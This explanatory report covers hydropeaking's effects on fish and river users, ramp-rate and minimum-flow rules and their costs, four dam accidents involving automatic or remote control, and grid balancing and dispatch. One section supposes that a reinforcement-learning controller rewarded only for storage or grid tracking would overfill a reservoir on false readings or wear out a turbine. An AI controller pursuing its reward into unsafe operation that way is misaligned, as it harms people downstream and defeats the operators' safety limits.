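The limit of 20 costs €424 a day, which is 1.5 per cent of the original revenue and a tenth of what the minimum flow costs. Halving the limit to 10 raises the cost to €2,270 a day. The €424 figure assumes the minimum flow is already in place. Without it, the flow has to climb from zero and the plan has to fit more water into the hours when power is expensive, so the same limit of 20 costs €2,331 a day, or about 8 per cent.

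### What the swings do to fish

Fish larvae can't swim against a strong current, so they stay in the shallows along the bank, where a quick drop in the water level can strand them and a quick rise can carry them away.

Schmutz, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Hydropeaking strands and displaces larval and juvenile fish across species*, measured stranding and displacement in two outdoor channels in Austria, each 40 metres long with a gravel bank on one side. Between 2012 and 2022 they ran 956 trials with more than 120,000 young trout, grayling, nase and barbel, varying the speed of the rise and fall, the time of day, the water temperature and the slope of the bank. Even when the water level fell by less than 0.4 centimetres a minute, a single event stranded 20 to 45 per cent of the larvae. Faster falls stranded about 60 per cent. Stranding differed little between species, but it was roughly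 twice as common at night as by day, and twice as common among fish under 17 millimetres as among those over 25.

These percentages apply to fish in a channel built to resemble a gravel bank. A whole river also has deeper water and other shelter, so one event probably strands a smaller share of its young fish. The researchers also added synthetic data points for the rarer outcomes before fitting the statistical model that produced the percentages, so the ranking of causes is more reliable than the exact figures.

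A river can recover more easily from one rapid change in flow than from many. In *Restless rivers*, Bätz, Hayes and colleagues compared Swiss and Austrian rivers and found that those with hydropeaking had about three ecologically relevant flow changes a day, 20 times as many as rivers fed by glaciers and 60 times as many as rivers fed by rain. They also used flume experiments on young nase to simulate how repeated falls in flow would affect a population. Fish that learned from experience declined more slowly at first, but after 50 to 75 falls, or 17 to 25 days at three falls a day, their numbers were about as low as those of fish that did not learn. The simulation assumes that no new fish arrive and that every stranded fish dies, so it illustrates a mechanism and does not forecast what would happen in a real river.

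Field data support this. In Austrian river reaches with less than one flow fluctuation a day, young brown trout were 2.3 times as dense as in reaches with more frequent hydropeaking, and young grayling 18 times as dense, according to *Promoting the compatibility of hydropower and biodiversity* by the ETH Board, which oversees Switzerland's federal technical universities and research institutes. Hydropeaked reaches may also differ in other ways, such as having straightened banks, so the changes in flow may not explain the whole gap.

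A ramp-rate limit slows each drop in the river's flow but doesn't make the drops less frequent. In the worked example, the flow still rises and falls by 88 cubic metres a second every day under the plan with a limit of 20.

### Danger to people

Researchers have studied the effects of these releases on fish far more than on people. One review, *The environmental impact of hydropower*, covers 109 articles on fish and changes in river flow within the day. Knowledge of the effects on people comes largely from accidents. In December 1995, water released from a dam on the Drac, near Grenoble in France, drowned six schoolchildren and an adult with them in the riverbed. In June 2014, operators at Larji Dam in northern India opened the gates, and the rising Beas river drowned 24 engineering students on an outing. A release can kill people in this way even when the dam and its equipment are working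 normally.

In *Impact of environmental flow policy on power system balancing costs*, Juutinen, Virk and colleagues tried to measure the danger directly by simulating the Ossauskoski power plant on Finland's Kemijoki river. They halved the permitted change in flow from 250 to 125 cubic metres a second per hour. At each point in the channel, they multiplied the water's depth by its speed, a common measure of whether a person can stay upright. The tighter limit moved only about 3 per cent of the channel into the low-danger class, which the researchers did not consider a significant improvement. They attribute this partly to the timber industry, which dredged the river for more than a century to float logs. The limit had more effect on the beaches, where the area affected by the daily swings shrank by 18 per cent.

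Depth times speed measures the danger at one moment, but not how long a swimmer or angler has to get out of the river. A slower rise protects people mainly by giving them that time, so the Finnish result probably understates how much a ramp-rate limit improves safety. In the worked example, if a gravel bank floods at 50 cubic metres a second, the abrupt plan floods it in a single step in the first high-priced hour. Under the limit of 20, the flow steps from 10 to 18 and then 38 before it passes 50, so someone on the gravel bank has about two hours to see the water rising.

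### Rules on minimum flow and ramp rate

Switzerland has one of the more demanding laws. Its Waters Protection Act requires operators of hydropeaking plants to manage their flows to minimise the effect on habitats and their typical species. According to the ETH Board, operators must remedy significant ecological harm by 2030, as far as is proportionate, and newly licensed plants must meet the same standard. Because the duty is to achieve a result, the permitted change in flow can differ between rivers.

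A review by Moreira et al. (2019), *Ecologically based criteria for hydropeaking mitigation*, found legal flow thresholds for hydropeaking only in Switzerland and Austria. In Canada and the United States, broader environmental laws could force operators to act.

Most non-federal hydropower dams in the United States need a licence from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, usually for 30 to 50 years. The licence can set minimum flows and ramp rates, so renewal is the main opportunity to change them. *Timing is everything* examines three hydropeaking plants on the Connecticut River whose licences were up for renewal. It proposes that releases normally equal inflow and depart from it only when power is most valuable, with seasonal caps on the size and number of departures. Capping the number would address repeated stranding, which a ramp rate does not.

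Federal dams have their own rules. The US Interior Department's 2016 plan for Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River let releases rise by up to 4,000 cubic feet a second (113 cubic metres a second) in an hour but fall by no more than 2,500 cubic feet a second (71 cubic metres a second).

A stricter limit on the fall makes sense for fish, because a falling river strands them. Moreira et al. found that most published thresholds concern falling water and the stranding of salmon and trout, along with minimum flows that keep spawning grounds wet. But an angler is in danger when the river rises. If the worked example limited only falls, to 20 cubic metres a second per hour, the plant could jump from 10 to 100, then run at 80, 70, 70, 90, 70, 50 and 30, and still earn the full €24,368. The angler would be in as much danger as under the abrupt plan.

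The period over which a rule measures the change matters as much as the limit it sets. How far the water level moves depends on the shape of the channel, but suppose a change in flow of 20 cubic metres a second moves it by 30 centimetres. Spread over an hour, that is half a centimetre a minute, just above the lower of the two rates at which stranding increased in the Austrian trials. If the turbines make the whole change in the first ten minutes, it is 3 centimetres a minute, the fastest rate in those trials. A rule that limits only the change from one hour to the next permits both. Schmutz and colleagues warn that stranding happens within minutes, so measurements taken half an hour or more apart can mislead.

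### What the rules cost producers

The most recent overview, *The Economics of Mitigating Flexible Hydropower* (Bipa, Pisaturo and Venus, 2026), reviews 35 studies and puts the loss from ramp-rate limits and minimum flows at 1 to 8 per cent of revenue. The range is wide because prices, plants and limits differ.

The worked example suggests that mild limits on ramping should cost almost nothing and that the cost should rise as the limits tighten. Detailed models show the same pattern. *Economics of Ramping Rate Restrictions at Hydro Power Plants* (Niu, 2014) reports three sets of simulations in which milder restrictions reduced profit by less than 2 to 3 per cent and the most severe by less than 7 to 10 per cent. *On the Economics of Ramping Rate Restrictions at Hydro Power Plants* (Niu and Insley, 2010) models a plant in Ontario and finds that a restriction can even increase total output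 by shifting production over the day. The worked example can't reproduce this because it assumes that the turbines are equally efficient at every flow.

Halving the ramp rate at Ossauskoski cost the plant €269,000 a year, or 1.12 per cent of its revenue. The plant generated as much electricity as before but sold more of it when prices were lower. It also offered less balancing power, which grid operators buy at short notice to correct mismatches between supply and demand. This reduction added €59,000 to other electricity users' costs.

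Small plants can lose much more. *Valued peaks* simulates one on the Kuusinkijoki, a trout and grayling river in north-eastern Finland. A minimum flow and a ramp-rate limit together cut the plant's annual revenue by 16.5 per cent, partly because the turbine ran at less efficient flows. The worked example loses 16.3 per cent under the same pair of rules, but the match is a coincidence. According to the study, 8 per cent more fishing visits would bring in as much as the Finnish plant loses. This may be true for the region, but the plant's owner would not necessarily receive any of the anglers' money.

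Studies also disagree about which rule costs more. *Hydropower flexibility valuation tool for flow requirement evaluation* (2022) found revenue more sensitive to ramp-rate limits than to minimum flows, the reverse of the worked example. Both results can be right because the costs depend on how tight each limit is. Tightening the example's ramp-rate limit to 5 cubic metres a second per hour raises its cost to €4,450 a day, slightly more than that of the minimum flow.

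It is harder to establish whether a rule is worth its cost. Juutinen and colleagues compared the two costs at Ossauskoski with the results of a survey in which households said what they would pay for a healthier river with better fishing and recreation. The average was €66.60 a year. They multiplied this by the 61,204 households in the river basin and by 8.2 per cent, the share of the main river that the plant affects, to get a yearly benefit of €334,247. This exceeds the costs by about €6,000 a year, but the uncertainty in the survey alone puts the result between a loss of €244,000 and a gain of €257,000. The estimate also relies on what people say they would pay and assumes that every kilometre of river is worth the same. The rule roughly breaks even on this evidence, and a regulator could reasonably decide either way.

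### The producers' case for flexibility

Every plan in the worked example generates the same 318 megawatt-hours a day, so the limits on river flow affect only the timing of generation. Compared with a steady release, the unrestricted plan moves 212 megawatt-hours from the cheap hours to the expensive ones. The minimum flow cuts this to 141, and the ramp-rate limit of 20 cuts it to 134.

Producers argue that the hydropower they generate when prices are high matters to everyone on the grid. Power is usually expensive when demand is high and there is little wind or sun, and without hydropower a gas plant would often have to fill the gap. Water Power Magazine, a trade publication, describes hydropower as a source of reserve capacity and frequency regulation as well as energy. Storage plants supply about a quarter of Switzerland's electricity and a third of Austria's. Bätz and colleagues cite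 projections that the need for flexible balancing capacity will grow ninefold by 2050.

*The value of hydropower flexibility for electricity system decarbonization*, a modelling study from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, calculates the cheapest mix of power plants for two linked regions that represent the Pacific Northwest and California. When reservoirs could operate more flexibly, the cheapest mix had more wind power and less gas, and both costs and emissions fell. Restricting how dams release water therefore makes a low-carbon grid more expensive, but the model's results also show that transmission lines and energy storage can partly substitute for the lost flexibility.

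The source of the replacement power also affects how people value the river. In the survey used for Ossauskoski, households would pay €92.90 a year if the replacement balancing power was emission-free and €66.60 if it slightly raised emissions. With emission-free replacement power, the estimated net gain from the tighter ramp rate rises from €6,000 to €138,000 a year, though the range of estimates still includes a loss.

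Grid planners can also overestimate how much flexibility rivers allow. Ploussard and colleagues report that the standard models of the western North American grid leave out environmental flow requirements and the links between dams on the same river. In such a model, a plant may increase its output faster than its licence permits. They warn that in extreme cases this error could contribute to blackouts.

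### Ways to keep most of the flexibility

A re-regulating basin, also called a compensation basin, is a small reservoir below the power station that takes in the turbines' uneven flow and releases it evenly. To even out the worked example's unrestricted plan to a steady 30 cubic metres a second, the basin would have to store 60 cubic metres a second for eight hours, or 1.73 million cubic metres. At a usable depth of 5 metres it would cover about 35 hectares, and a narrow valley may not have that much flat land. With the basin, the owner would earn €4,662 a day more than under the minimum flow and the ramp-rate limit of 20, or about €1.7 million a year if every day had the same prices. Bipa and colleagues conclude that basins protect rivers better than operating rules do and can pay for themselves, especially if they also serve other purposes. If a lake is nearby, the plant can discharge directly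 into it, which leaves the river in between with a low but constant flow.

With a battery, a plant can store power when prices are low and sell it when they are high, while its turbines stay within the river's limits. In the example, restoring the unrestricted pattern of sales would take about 78 megawatt-hours of storage, ignoring losses. The engineering firm Gruner (2026) told a conference in Porto that batteries can smooth turbine operation without giving up market revenue. It also listed obstacles, including high investment costs, short battery life under heavy use and uncertain income.

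Operators can also start the turbines more slowly. A plant with enough time and turbine capacity can often avoid abrupt changes in flow without losing revenue, so the worked example suggests looking first for the strictest limit on those changes that costs nothing. Any owner with a scheduling program can find it by tightening the limit until revenue starts to fall.

Sirens and warning signs don't reduce revenue, because they leave the flow unchanged. They do nothing for fish, and they protect people only if they hear the siren, understand it and can leave in time. Someone who is deaf, wearing headphones or standing beside loud rapids may get no warning. A small first release followed by a pause is more reliable, because people notice the water rising while they can still walk out.

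### Quarter-hour prices and automated trading

European electricity markets have moved to shorter trading periods. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (2026) explains that hourly trading made power plants change their output together at the start of each hour, which disturbed the grid's frequency. Quarter-hourly auctions, which Germany introduced for trading within the day in 2014, let plants change output in smaller, more frequent steps. The larger day-ahead markets switched to 15-minute periods on 30 September 2025. HYDROGRID, which sells hydropower scheduling software, advertises in its blog post *The 15-Minute Market Revolution* that its automated platform was ready for the change, but the post gives no data on river flows.

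Pricing power by the quarter-hour could reduce or increase the disturbance to rivers. Changing the flow in four steps of 5 cubic metres a second disturbs a river less than one step of 20. But if prices rise and fall from one quarter-hour to the next, a plant run only for revenue earns more by raising and lowering its flow just as often, and automated trading removes the staff time that used to make such frequent changes impractical.

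No published study appears to have isolated the effect of either change on river flows. Hydropeaking was already increasing on many regulated Nordic rivers in the decade before 2018, while wind power was expanding, so a further rise after 2025 would not by itself show that shorter trading periods were responsible. *Hydraulic classification of hydropeaking stages in a river reach* simulates future scenarios in which the flow in a stretch of the Umeälven in northern Sweden changes 12 to 60 times a day. River gauges that record only hourly averages can miss such frequent changes.

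## Accidents at dams in which automatic control took part

Automatic or remotely operated equipment did unintended damage in four accidents between 2002 and 2020. These accidents differ from hydropeaking, in which planned releases endanger people. They happened at two dams in Canada, a pumped-storage plant in the United States and a large power station in Russia. None of the controllers used machine learning.

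### Cleveland Dam, Canada, 2020

Cleveland Dam holds back one of the reservoirs that supply drinking water to the Vancouver region. Surplus water leaves through a drum gate, a hollow steel structure 21 metres wide and 7 metres tall that floats on water in a chamber beneath it. Draining the chamber lowers the gate and lets water from the reservoir pour over the top. An automatic controller raised and lowered the gate to keep either the reservoir level or the flow in the Capilano River steady. In the wetter months, it moved the gate almost continuously.

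The dam's owner, the regional authority Metro Vancouver, had adopted automatic control because of an earlier accident. According to *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, a case study that Metro Vancouver staff reviewed, the gate dropped unexpectedly in 2001 and trapped four people who were fishing. On a consultant's advice, Metro Vancouver replaced the mechanical controls with electronic ones. The new system caused another unplanned release in June 2002, while engineers were still commissioning it.

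Metro Vancouver then added duplicate sensors for the reservoir level and gate position, a river gauge to detect changes in flow, alarms for its operators, cameras and signs. It also considered a public warning system but decided against it because of technical difficulties, so by 2020 there was still no alarm to warn people standing in the river.

At about 1.40 pm on 1 October 2020, the gate began to lower during maintenance work. The flow just below the dam rose from about 50 to 325 cubic metres a second, and the river rose from 1.8 to 4 metres. An eyewitness estimated that it rose three metres in three minutes. It was salmon season, and people were fishing in the river, which runs partly between near-vertical canyon walls. Some swam to shore, and two men climbed about 15 metres up a cliff by holding on to trees. The water swept away at least five people and killed two of them, a father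 and his son. Daily Hive (2020) reported that the flow stopped only after staff raised the gate manually.

A week later, Metro Vancouver (2020) announced that the clearest contributing factor was human error in programming the gate's control system. It later dismissed three employees, according to The Canadian Press' *Three workers dismissed by Metro Vancouver after fatal incident at Cleveland Dam* (2020). The announcement gave no technical description of the error, so it is unclear whether the mistake had been in the program for years or somebody introduced it during the maintenance.

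Metro Vancouver also said that a public safety assessment earlier in 2020 had found the dam consistent with industry best practice. If so, best practice did not require a public alarm at a dam with two previous accidental releases. CTV News' *Most recent reports show Metro Vancouver fell behind safety recommendations* draws on safety reviews from 2009 and 2016 that the broadcaster obtained through freedom of information requests. According to North Shore Daily Post's *Metro Vancouver failed to act on dam safety report*, Metro Vancouver never carried out a 2012 recommendation to publish weekly forecasts of releases. The newspaper believes such forecasts could have prevented the deaths, but this is doubtful because they cover planned releases, and this one was an accident. Sirens linked to the river gauge would have been more likely to prevent the deaths, though they would have had to sound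 almost immediately.

In 2021 Metro Vancouver installed an emergency override on the spillway gate, along with fencing and new signs. It also put sirens on six poles along the river as an interim measure, according to Global News' *Warning sirens coming to Capilano River following deadly dam accident*. The permanent system, a network of lights, sirens and a river level gauge, is still unfinished. Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Safety Enhancements Program* gives 2027 as the target for completing it, whereas the case study's timetable scheduled installation for 2025 and 2026. Metro Vancouver tests its alarms silently every day and audibly every month. The alarms don't sound when heavy rain or melting snow raises the river. Metro Vancouver's *Water Committee Agenda* (2026) includes a report that inspections in 2025 found no unsafe conditions at any of its dams.

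The type of gate also contributed to the danger. A drum gate stays up only while there is enough water beneath it and little water inside it, and many faults therefore make it open. *Drum gates are complex mechanical systems that must be carefully operated* lists eight incidents since 1941, and in six of them a gate opened unintentionally. Opening is the safer failure for the dam, which might otherwise overflow, but it is more dangerous for people in the river.

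### Barrett Chute, Canada, 2002

On Sunday 23 June 2002, Ontario Power Generation, the province's power company, released excess water through remotely operated gates at its Barrett Chute hydroelectric station on the Madawaska River. The release killed two people, although the gates' controls had no known fault.

A remote operator relies on readings such as water levels and gate positions, which don't show whether anyone is on the rocks below. About twenty people were sunbathing and swimming downriver at High Falls, according to a case summary by the United Steelworkers union (USW). The blogger tcnorris, in *More Harris Legacy* (2005), quotes a Globe and Mail report that a surge from a rarely used gate swept a group of sunbathers over a 10-metre cliff. Because the gate seldom opened, the bathers had little reason to expect the water. A 31-year-old mother and her eight-year-old son died.

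Police charged Ontario Power Generation and two employees with two counts of criminal negligence causing death and seven of criminal negligence causing bodily harm (SooToday, *Ontario Power Generation charged in dam drowning deaths*, 2004). The court acquitted all three in 2006. The acquittal doesn't settle whether the operating procedure was good enough, because one test for criminal negligence is a marked departure from reasonable standards, and ordinary carelessness may not meet it.

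Probe International's *Conspiracy of chances* (2009) reprints a press account, written within three months of the deaths, that attributes them to coincidences over months and years followed by one fatal decision. Its explanation is provisional, because the police were still investigating and the company had told its staff not to talk. But if a person decided to release the water, as the account says, better control software would have carried out the same decision. A small first release followed by a pause would have given the bathers time to leave.

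In 2011 the Canadian Dam Association published guidelines for public safety around dams. They cover dangers like this one, where the dam itself is sound.

### Taum Sauk, United States, 2005

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri usually pumped water to a reservoir on a mountaintop at night and let it run back down through the turbines by day. A ring of dumped rock, topped by a concrete wall about 3 metres high, held the water in. The original reservoir had no spillway, so it would overflow unless the pumps stopped in time. As the water approached the top of the wall, a programmable logic controller had to stop one pump and then the other.

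*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent panel's report on the accident for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes how the controller measured the water level with pressure sensors hanging deep in the reservoir. The pressure at a sensor gives the depth of water above it, and the controller adds the sensor's height to get the surface level. If the sensor moves up by a metre and the controller still uses the old height, the reading is a metre too low.

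The owner, AmerenUE, installed these sensors in 2004 while lining the reservoir to stop leaks. To avoid drilling through the new liner, it attached the pipe that held the sensors to two steel cables, which it secured only at the top and bottom of the reservoir. Water from the pumps gradually pushed the pipe out of line and pulled the sensors upwards.

On 27 September 2005, staff found the water within 10 centimetres of the top of the wall at one place. They removed one sensor that didn't match the others from the average and added 12 centimetres to the reading. In October they saw that the pipe had moved, and they lowered the levels at which the pumps stopped by about 60 centimetres "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", according to an internal message. The Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems* reports that the plant's superintendent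 warned at least ten colleagues that the broken gauges could cause an overflow. The company broke FERC's rules by not telling the regulator. A vice president later said that managers had thought the temporary fixes were enough.

As a backup, two probes near the top of the wall completed an electrical circuit when water touched them, which was supposed to stop the pumps whatever the pressure sensors indicated. At first, either probe could stop the pumps, but in December 2004 somebody changed the program so that both had to stay wet for a minute. Somebody also raised the probes. The investigators never found out when or why, though according to one message, the probes' height was meant to prevent waves from stopping the pumps unnecessarily. The wall had settled unevenly over forty years, and 33 of its panels were now lower than the upper probe.

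| | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Automatic stop for the last pump, before October 2005 | 30 cm below |
| Automatic stop for the last pump, from October 2005 | 90 cm below |
| Backup probes, as first installed | 30 and 24 cm below |
| Backup probes, as found after the accident | about 12 and 21 cm above |
| Reading when the last pump stopped | 100 cm below |
| Estimated true level at its highest | 12 to 20 cm above |

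On the evening of 13 December, with both pumps running, the displayed level stayed flat for twelve minutes while the pumps must have added about 60 centimetres of water. The panel's most likely explanation is that the sensors were rising as fast as the surface. The first pump stopped automatically at 4.39 the next morning. At 5.15 an operator in a distant control centre stopped the second by hand, following an instruction to stop it just short of the automatic limit. The operator was relying on the same false reading that the controller used, and water had already been running over the wall for about eight minutes.

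The overflow washed away the rock and opened a gap about 220 metres wide. The reservoir emptied in roughly 25 minutes, at an average of 3,600 cubic metres a second, eleven times the peak flow at Cleveland Dam. ENR's *Independent panel named to investigate Missouri reservoir failure* reports that the water knocked a house off its foundation and injured three children among the five people inside. It also tore through a state park and campground, where there would probably have been many more people in July. *Peak Discharge, Flood Profile, Flood Inundation, and Debris Movement* (Rydlund, 2006) estimates that the flood damaged about 180 acres (73 hectares) of woodland. Below the plant's lower reservoir, the river rose by only about 60 centimetres and stayed within its banks.

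Based on the panel's figures, the backup would probably have worked at its original height. One pump raised the nearly full reservoir by 30 centimetres in about 15 minutes. The water would have reached the upper probe about 12 minutes before it reached the lowest point of the wall, so even with the one-minute delay the pump would have stopped about 11 minutes before any overflow. This assumes that the probes still controlled the last pump running, but a programming error in September 2005 had disconnected them from one of the two pumps. In the panel's timeline that pump had already stopped, although another passage of the report names it as the last one running.

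AmerenUE could also have found the sensor error by comparing the reservoir sensors with a pressure gauge it already had in the power station, which gave a second estimate of the reservoir level when the water was still. The two estimates had agreed closely in early 2005, but on the morning before the accident the gauge read 1.3 metres higher than the sensors. The gauge was less precise, but that could not easily explain such a large gap.

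Hendron and colleagues blamed the loose sensors, the misplaced probes, a margin too small for the instruments, the near absence of visual checks and the lack of a spillway. The Missouri Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, emphasised management failures and delayed repairs, according to the Southeast Missourian's *PSC Taum Sauk collapse was Ameren management failure*. Both explanations fit the evidence, since managers knew about the faulty readings for more than two months and kept pumping. The commission called for one official to oversee safety at all the company's plants and, as Water Power Magazine reported, for a programme to protect whistleblowers. AmerenUE planned to have an independent team check its engineering and operations. It rebuilt the embankment in compacted concrete, and the plant returned to service in 2010.

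### Sayano-Shushenskaya, Russia, 2009

At Taum Sauk, the controller received a false measurement. At the Sayano-Shushenskaya power station in Siberia, instruments recorded the danger correctly, but the turbine kept running.

The station had ten turbines with a combined output of 6,400 megawatts. Its controls adjusted that output to the needs of the grid, and on the night of 16 August 2009 they did so with Turbine 2, the only one with a new electro-hydraulic governor. At the water pressure that night, the turbines could run at up to 265 megawatts or, preferably, between 570 and 640. The range between 265 and 570 was "not recommended", because the water pulsated and shook the turbine. During the night, Turbine 2 went from 600 megawatts to 200 and back, passing through that range each time.

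Turbine 2 had vibrated for years. Repairs in early 2009 made the vibration worse, and by July it exceeded the permitted limit. On the morning of 17 August it reached 0.84 millimetres at one bearing, more than four times the level at the other turbines. At 8.12 the controls reduced the turbine's output, which took it into the discouraged range again. A minute later, the bolts that held down its cover broke. Water pressure threw the cover and the 900-tonne rotor upwards, and water flooded the turbine hall.

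The accident killed 75 people, all of them at the plant, so these deaths are not evidence of a danger to people along the river. The flooding continued because the gates on the turbines' intake pipes stayed open. The station had lost its power supply, and workers had to close the gates by hand, finishing more than an hour after the accident. Rostekhnadzor, the Russian safety regulator, said the automatic shutdown of these gates had failed, but the company that designed the safety system denied it.

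Rostekhnadzor concluded in its October 2009 report that vibration had worn out the bolts through metal fatigue. Investigators examined 49 of them and found fatigue cracks in 41. In eight of those, the cracks covered more than 90 per cent of the cross-section. At least six nuts were missing.

A November 2010 article in the trade journal *International Water Power and Dam Construction* instead attributes the final blow to water hammer, a shock that occurs when moving water stops or reverses abruptly. If the vanes that admit water to a turbine close too fast, the water already below the turbine keeps moving, leaves a near-vacuum behind it, then rushes back and strikes the turbine from underneath. The article suggests that somebody may have set the governor to close the vanes unsafely fast so that the station could respond more quickly to the grid. A review for the accident's tenth anniversary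 found that nothing discovered since the article had made this explanation less plausible.

The two explanations overlap, because both require weakened bolts. The evidence for fatigue is stronger, since investigators could examine the cracked bolts, while the case for water hammer rests mainly on how sudden and nearly vertical the force was. If fatigue alone caused the failure, the controller contributed by repeatedly taking the turbine through the discouraged range. If water hammer broke the weakened bolts, a single fast command from the controller may have set it off.

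The station could have met the grid's demand with its turbines crossing the discouraged range, between 265 and 570 megawatts, far less often. Nine turbines were producing a total of 4,400 megawatts when the accident happened. With seven running between 570 and 640 megawatts and two below 265, they could have supplied anything from 3,990 to 5,010 megawatts without any turbine entering that range. This calculation ignores the condition of the individual machines and the water that turbines waste at low output, but it suggests that engineers could have barred turbines from the range in normal operation, except for brief crossings when starting or stopping, with little effect on the grid. RusHydro, the station's owner, had replaced all ten turbines by the end of 2014.

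### Sorting the causes

A single label fits none of these accidents well.

| Accident | Wrong goal | Fault | Missing measurement | Management failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Dam | No, nobody wanted the release | Error in the gate's program | People in the river | No public alarm after two earlier releases |
| Barrett Chute | Partly: shedding water with bathers below | None known | People on the rocks | Alleged, but the court acquitted |
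| Taum Sauk | No, the pumps were meant to stop below the top | Sensors slipped and read too low | Water at the wall's lowest points | Known fault left unrepaired |
| Sayano-Shushenskaya | Partly: following demand through a harmful range | Cracked bolts and missing nuts | No, instruments recorded the vibration | Turbine kept running above its vibration limit |

Faults were the main cause of the accidents at Cleveland Dam and Taum Sauk, and management made those faults more dangerous. Both controllers had reasonable goals. At Taum Sauk, though, the backup's objective did harm, because somebody appears to have considered reducing unnecessary stops more important than shutting down earlier.

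Barrett Chute best fits the claim that narrow objectives cause harm. The release of water achieved its purpose, which did not include protecting the people it killed. But people made the decision, so the case supports the claim about goals in general and is little evidence about automatic controllers. Sayano-Shushenskaya fits the claim partly. The controller was not penalized for running the turbine in its "not recommended" range, and the wear this caused built up in bolts that nobody had replaced.

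The classification depends on how far back investigators look for causes. A slipped sensor is a fault on the day of the accident, but installing it without proper anchors was a design decision, and leaving it there after October was a management decision. Investigators nearly always find a management failure if they look long enough, so that label is less informative than the other three.

### A learned controller in the same four places

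No learned program was involved in these accidents, but they are evidence about the conditions in which one would work. If AmerenUE had replaced its pumping rules with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the policy would have received the same false water level. A reward for storing more water would have favored filling the reservoir to whatever limit that reading allowed. Protection against overfilling would still have depended on two probes set higher than the low points of the wall.

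Software that looks for anomalies might have done better. The recorded water level stayed constant for twelve minutes while both pumps were running, which is physically implausible, and the gauges disagreed by 1.3 metres. A simple program could have flagged both problems without machine learning. It is not clear that another alert would have changed the outcome, because the staff had already seen water near the top of the wall, identified the moving pipe and predicted an overflow in writing. They had no rule that stopped the plant until somebody repaired the sensors.

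At Barrett Chute, a camera with machine-learning image recognition could have detected people on the rocks, which a level gauge can't do. It would miss some people, for example in fog or under trees, so an operator who treated an empty picture as permission to open the gate might take more risk than before. The camera would reduce the danger only if detecting someone could delay a release.

At Sayano-Shushenskaya, a conventional program could have shared the load between turbines as in the calculation above. A learned policy trained to track the grid as closely as possible, with no penalty for wear, might have made the crossings more frequent.

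The accidents provide no evidence about failures specific to learned policies, such as erratic behaviour in conditions absent from the training data. They also can't show whether automatic control is more or less dangerous than manual control. All four are known because they ended badly, and nobody has counted the comparable plants that ran safely. Cleveland Dam allows a small comparison within one site. Its mechanical controls failed in 2001, its electronic ones failed during commissioning in 2002, and Metro Vancouver reports no similar unintended release in the following eighteen years. That record is consistent with automation having made the gate more reliable. The years without a release may also have made people more confident that it was safe to stand in the river below.

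## Power grids: cost, disconnection and controllers that act on each other

Each of the dam accidents began with a single gate, reservoir or turbine. On a power grid, thousands of controllers act on one shared frequency and on each other's voltages, so a device that protects its owner's equipment can shift the problem to everyone else on the grid within seconds. One of the grid's two main calculations keeps supply and demand in balance and the other chooses the cheapest power plants, and much of the harm depends on what these calculations leave out.

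### Area control error

Operators divide a large interconnected grid into areas, and each area has to balance its own supply and demand. Frequency alone doesn't show where a shortage is, because it falls everywhere at once. Every few seconds, control centres therefore calculate an area control error:

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + bias × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

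Exports are net, so imports count as negative. The bias, in megawatts per hertz, is an estimate of how much the area's own turbines and customers adjust automatically when the frequency changes.

Suppose a 500-megawatt power station fails in an area with a bias of 2,000 megawatts per hertz, and the frequency settles at 59.95 hertz instead of 60. Automatic responses inside the area make up 2,000 × 0.05, or 100 megawatts, and the other 400 megawatts flow in from the neighbours. The area's error is −400 − 100 = −500 megawatts, exactly the power it lost. The neighbours have a combined bias of 8,000 megawatts per hertz and export 400 megawatts more than planned, so their error is 400 − 400 = 0 and their control centres do nothing further. The area with the failure raises the setpoints of its own plants until its error returns to zero.

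Disconnecting customers who are using 500 megawatts would also return the error to zero. The formula has no term for people without power, because a disconnected customer has no demand.

### Dispatch and the price of a blackout

Dispatch is a cost calculation with limits:

choose each plant's output to minimise the sum of (cost per megawatt-hour × output),
so that total output equals demand plus losses,
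each plant stays within its capacity,
and the flow on each line stays within its limit

For example, a city might need 600 megawatts. A plant in the hills can produce 700 at $20 a megawatt-hour, but the line to the city carries only 400. A plant in the city can produce 300 at $80. The cheapest dispatch is 400 megawatts from the hill plant and 200 from the city plant, which costs $24,000 an hour. Without the line limit, the hill plant could supply all 600 for $12,000 an hour.

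If demand rises to 750 megawatts, no solution satisfies the balance, because the two plants can deliver only 700. Planners avoid this by letting the program leave some demand unserved at a penalty price, called the value of lost load. At an assumed $10,000 a megawatt-hour, the missing 50 megawatts add $500,000 an hour to a generating cost of $32,000.

The assumed value of lost load also affects how often shortages happen. If the city is 50 megawatts short for five hours a year, a reserve plant would avoid $2.5 million of lost load a year. A planner would reject a plant that costs $4 million a year to keep ready, but would build it if the value were $20,000 per megawatt-hour. Economists usually estimate the value of lost load by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by dividing economic output by electricity use, and then average it over a region.

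The average undervalues supply to people who need electricity badly but use little of it. A home ventilator might draw 100 watts, so a ten-hour outage deprives it of one kilowatt-hour, which the objective counts as a $10 loss. Losing five kilowatts of electric heating for the same ten hours counts as a $500 loss, whether the people in the house are healthy adults in spring or a newborn in freezing weather.

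A uniform value can also make some places more likely to be disconnected. Suppose the program can cut off either a district beside the substation or one at the end of a long line that loses 4 per cent of the power sent down it. Saving 50 megawatts at the substation means cutting 50 in the near district but only 48 in the far one. The program chooses the far district in every shortage, because this lowers the total cost by $20,000 an hour. The total is also the same whether ten districts lose power for an hour each or one district loses it for ten hours.

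Setting a separate value for each customer on avoiding an outage would not necessarily help, since richer people can offer more. A list of customers the utility must not disconnect, with a limit on how long anyone else's outage can last, protects people more reliably if the list is complete.

### Texas, February 2021

In Texas the list was incomplete. A winter storm froze power plants and gas equipment while demand for heating rose. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid with only small links to its neighbours, so it could import little power. Early on 15 February the frequency fell to about 59.3 hertz. A joint inquiry by staff of FERC and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for grids in the United States and Canada, found that the frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. Had it stayed there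 for nine minutes, relays protecting the generators could have disconnected them, and the whole grid might have collapsed.

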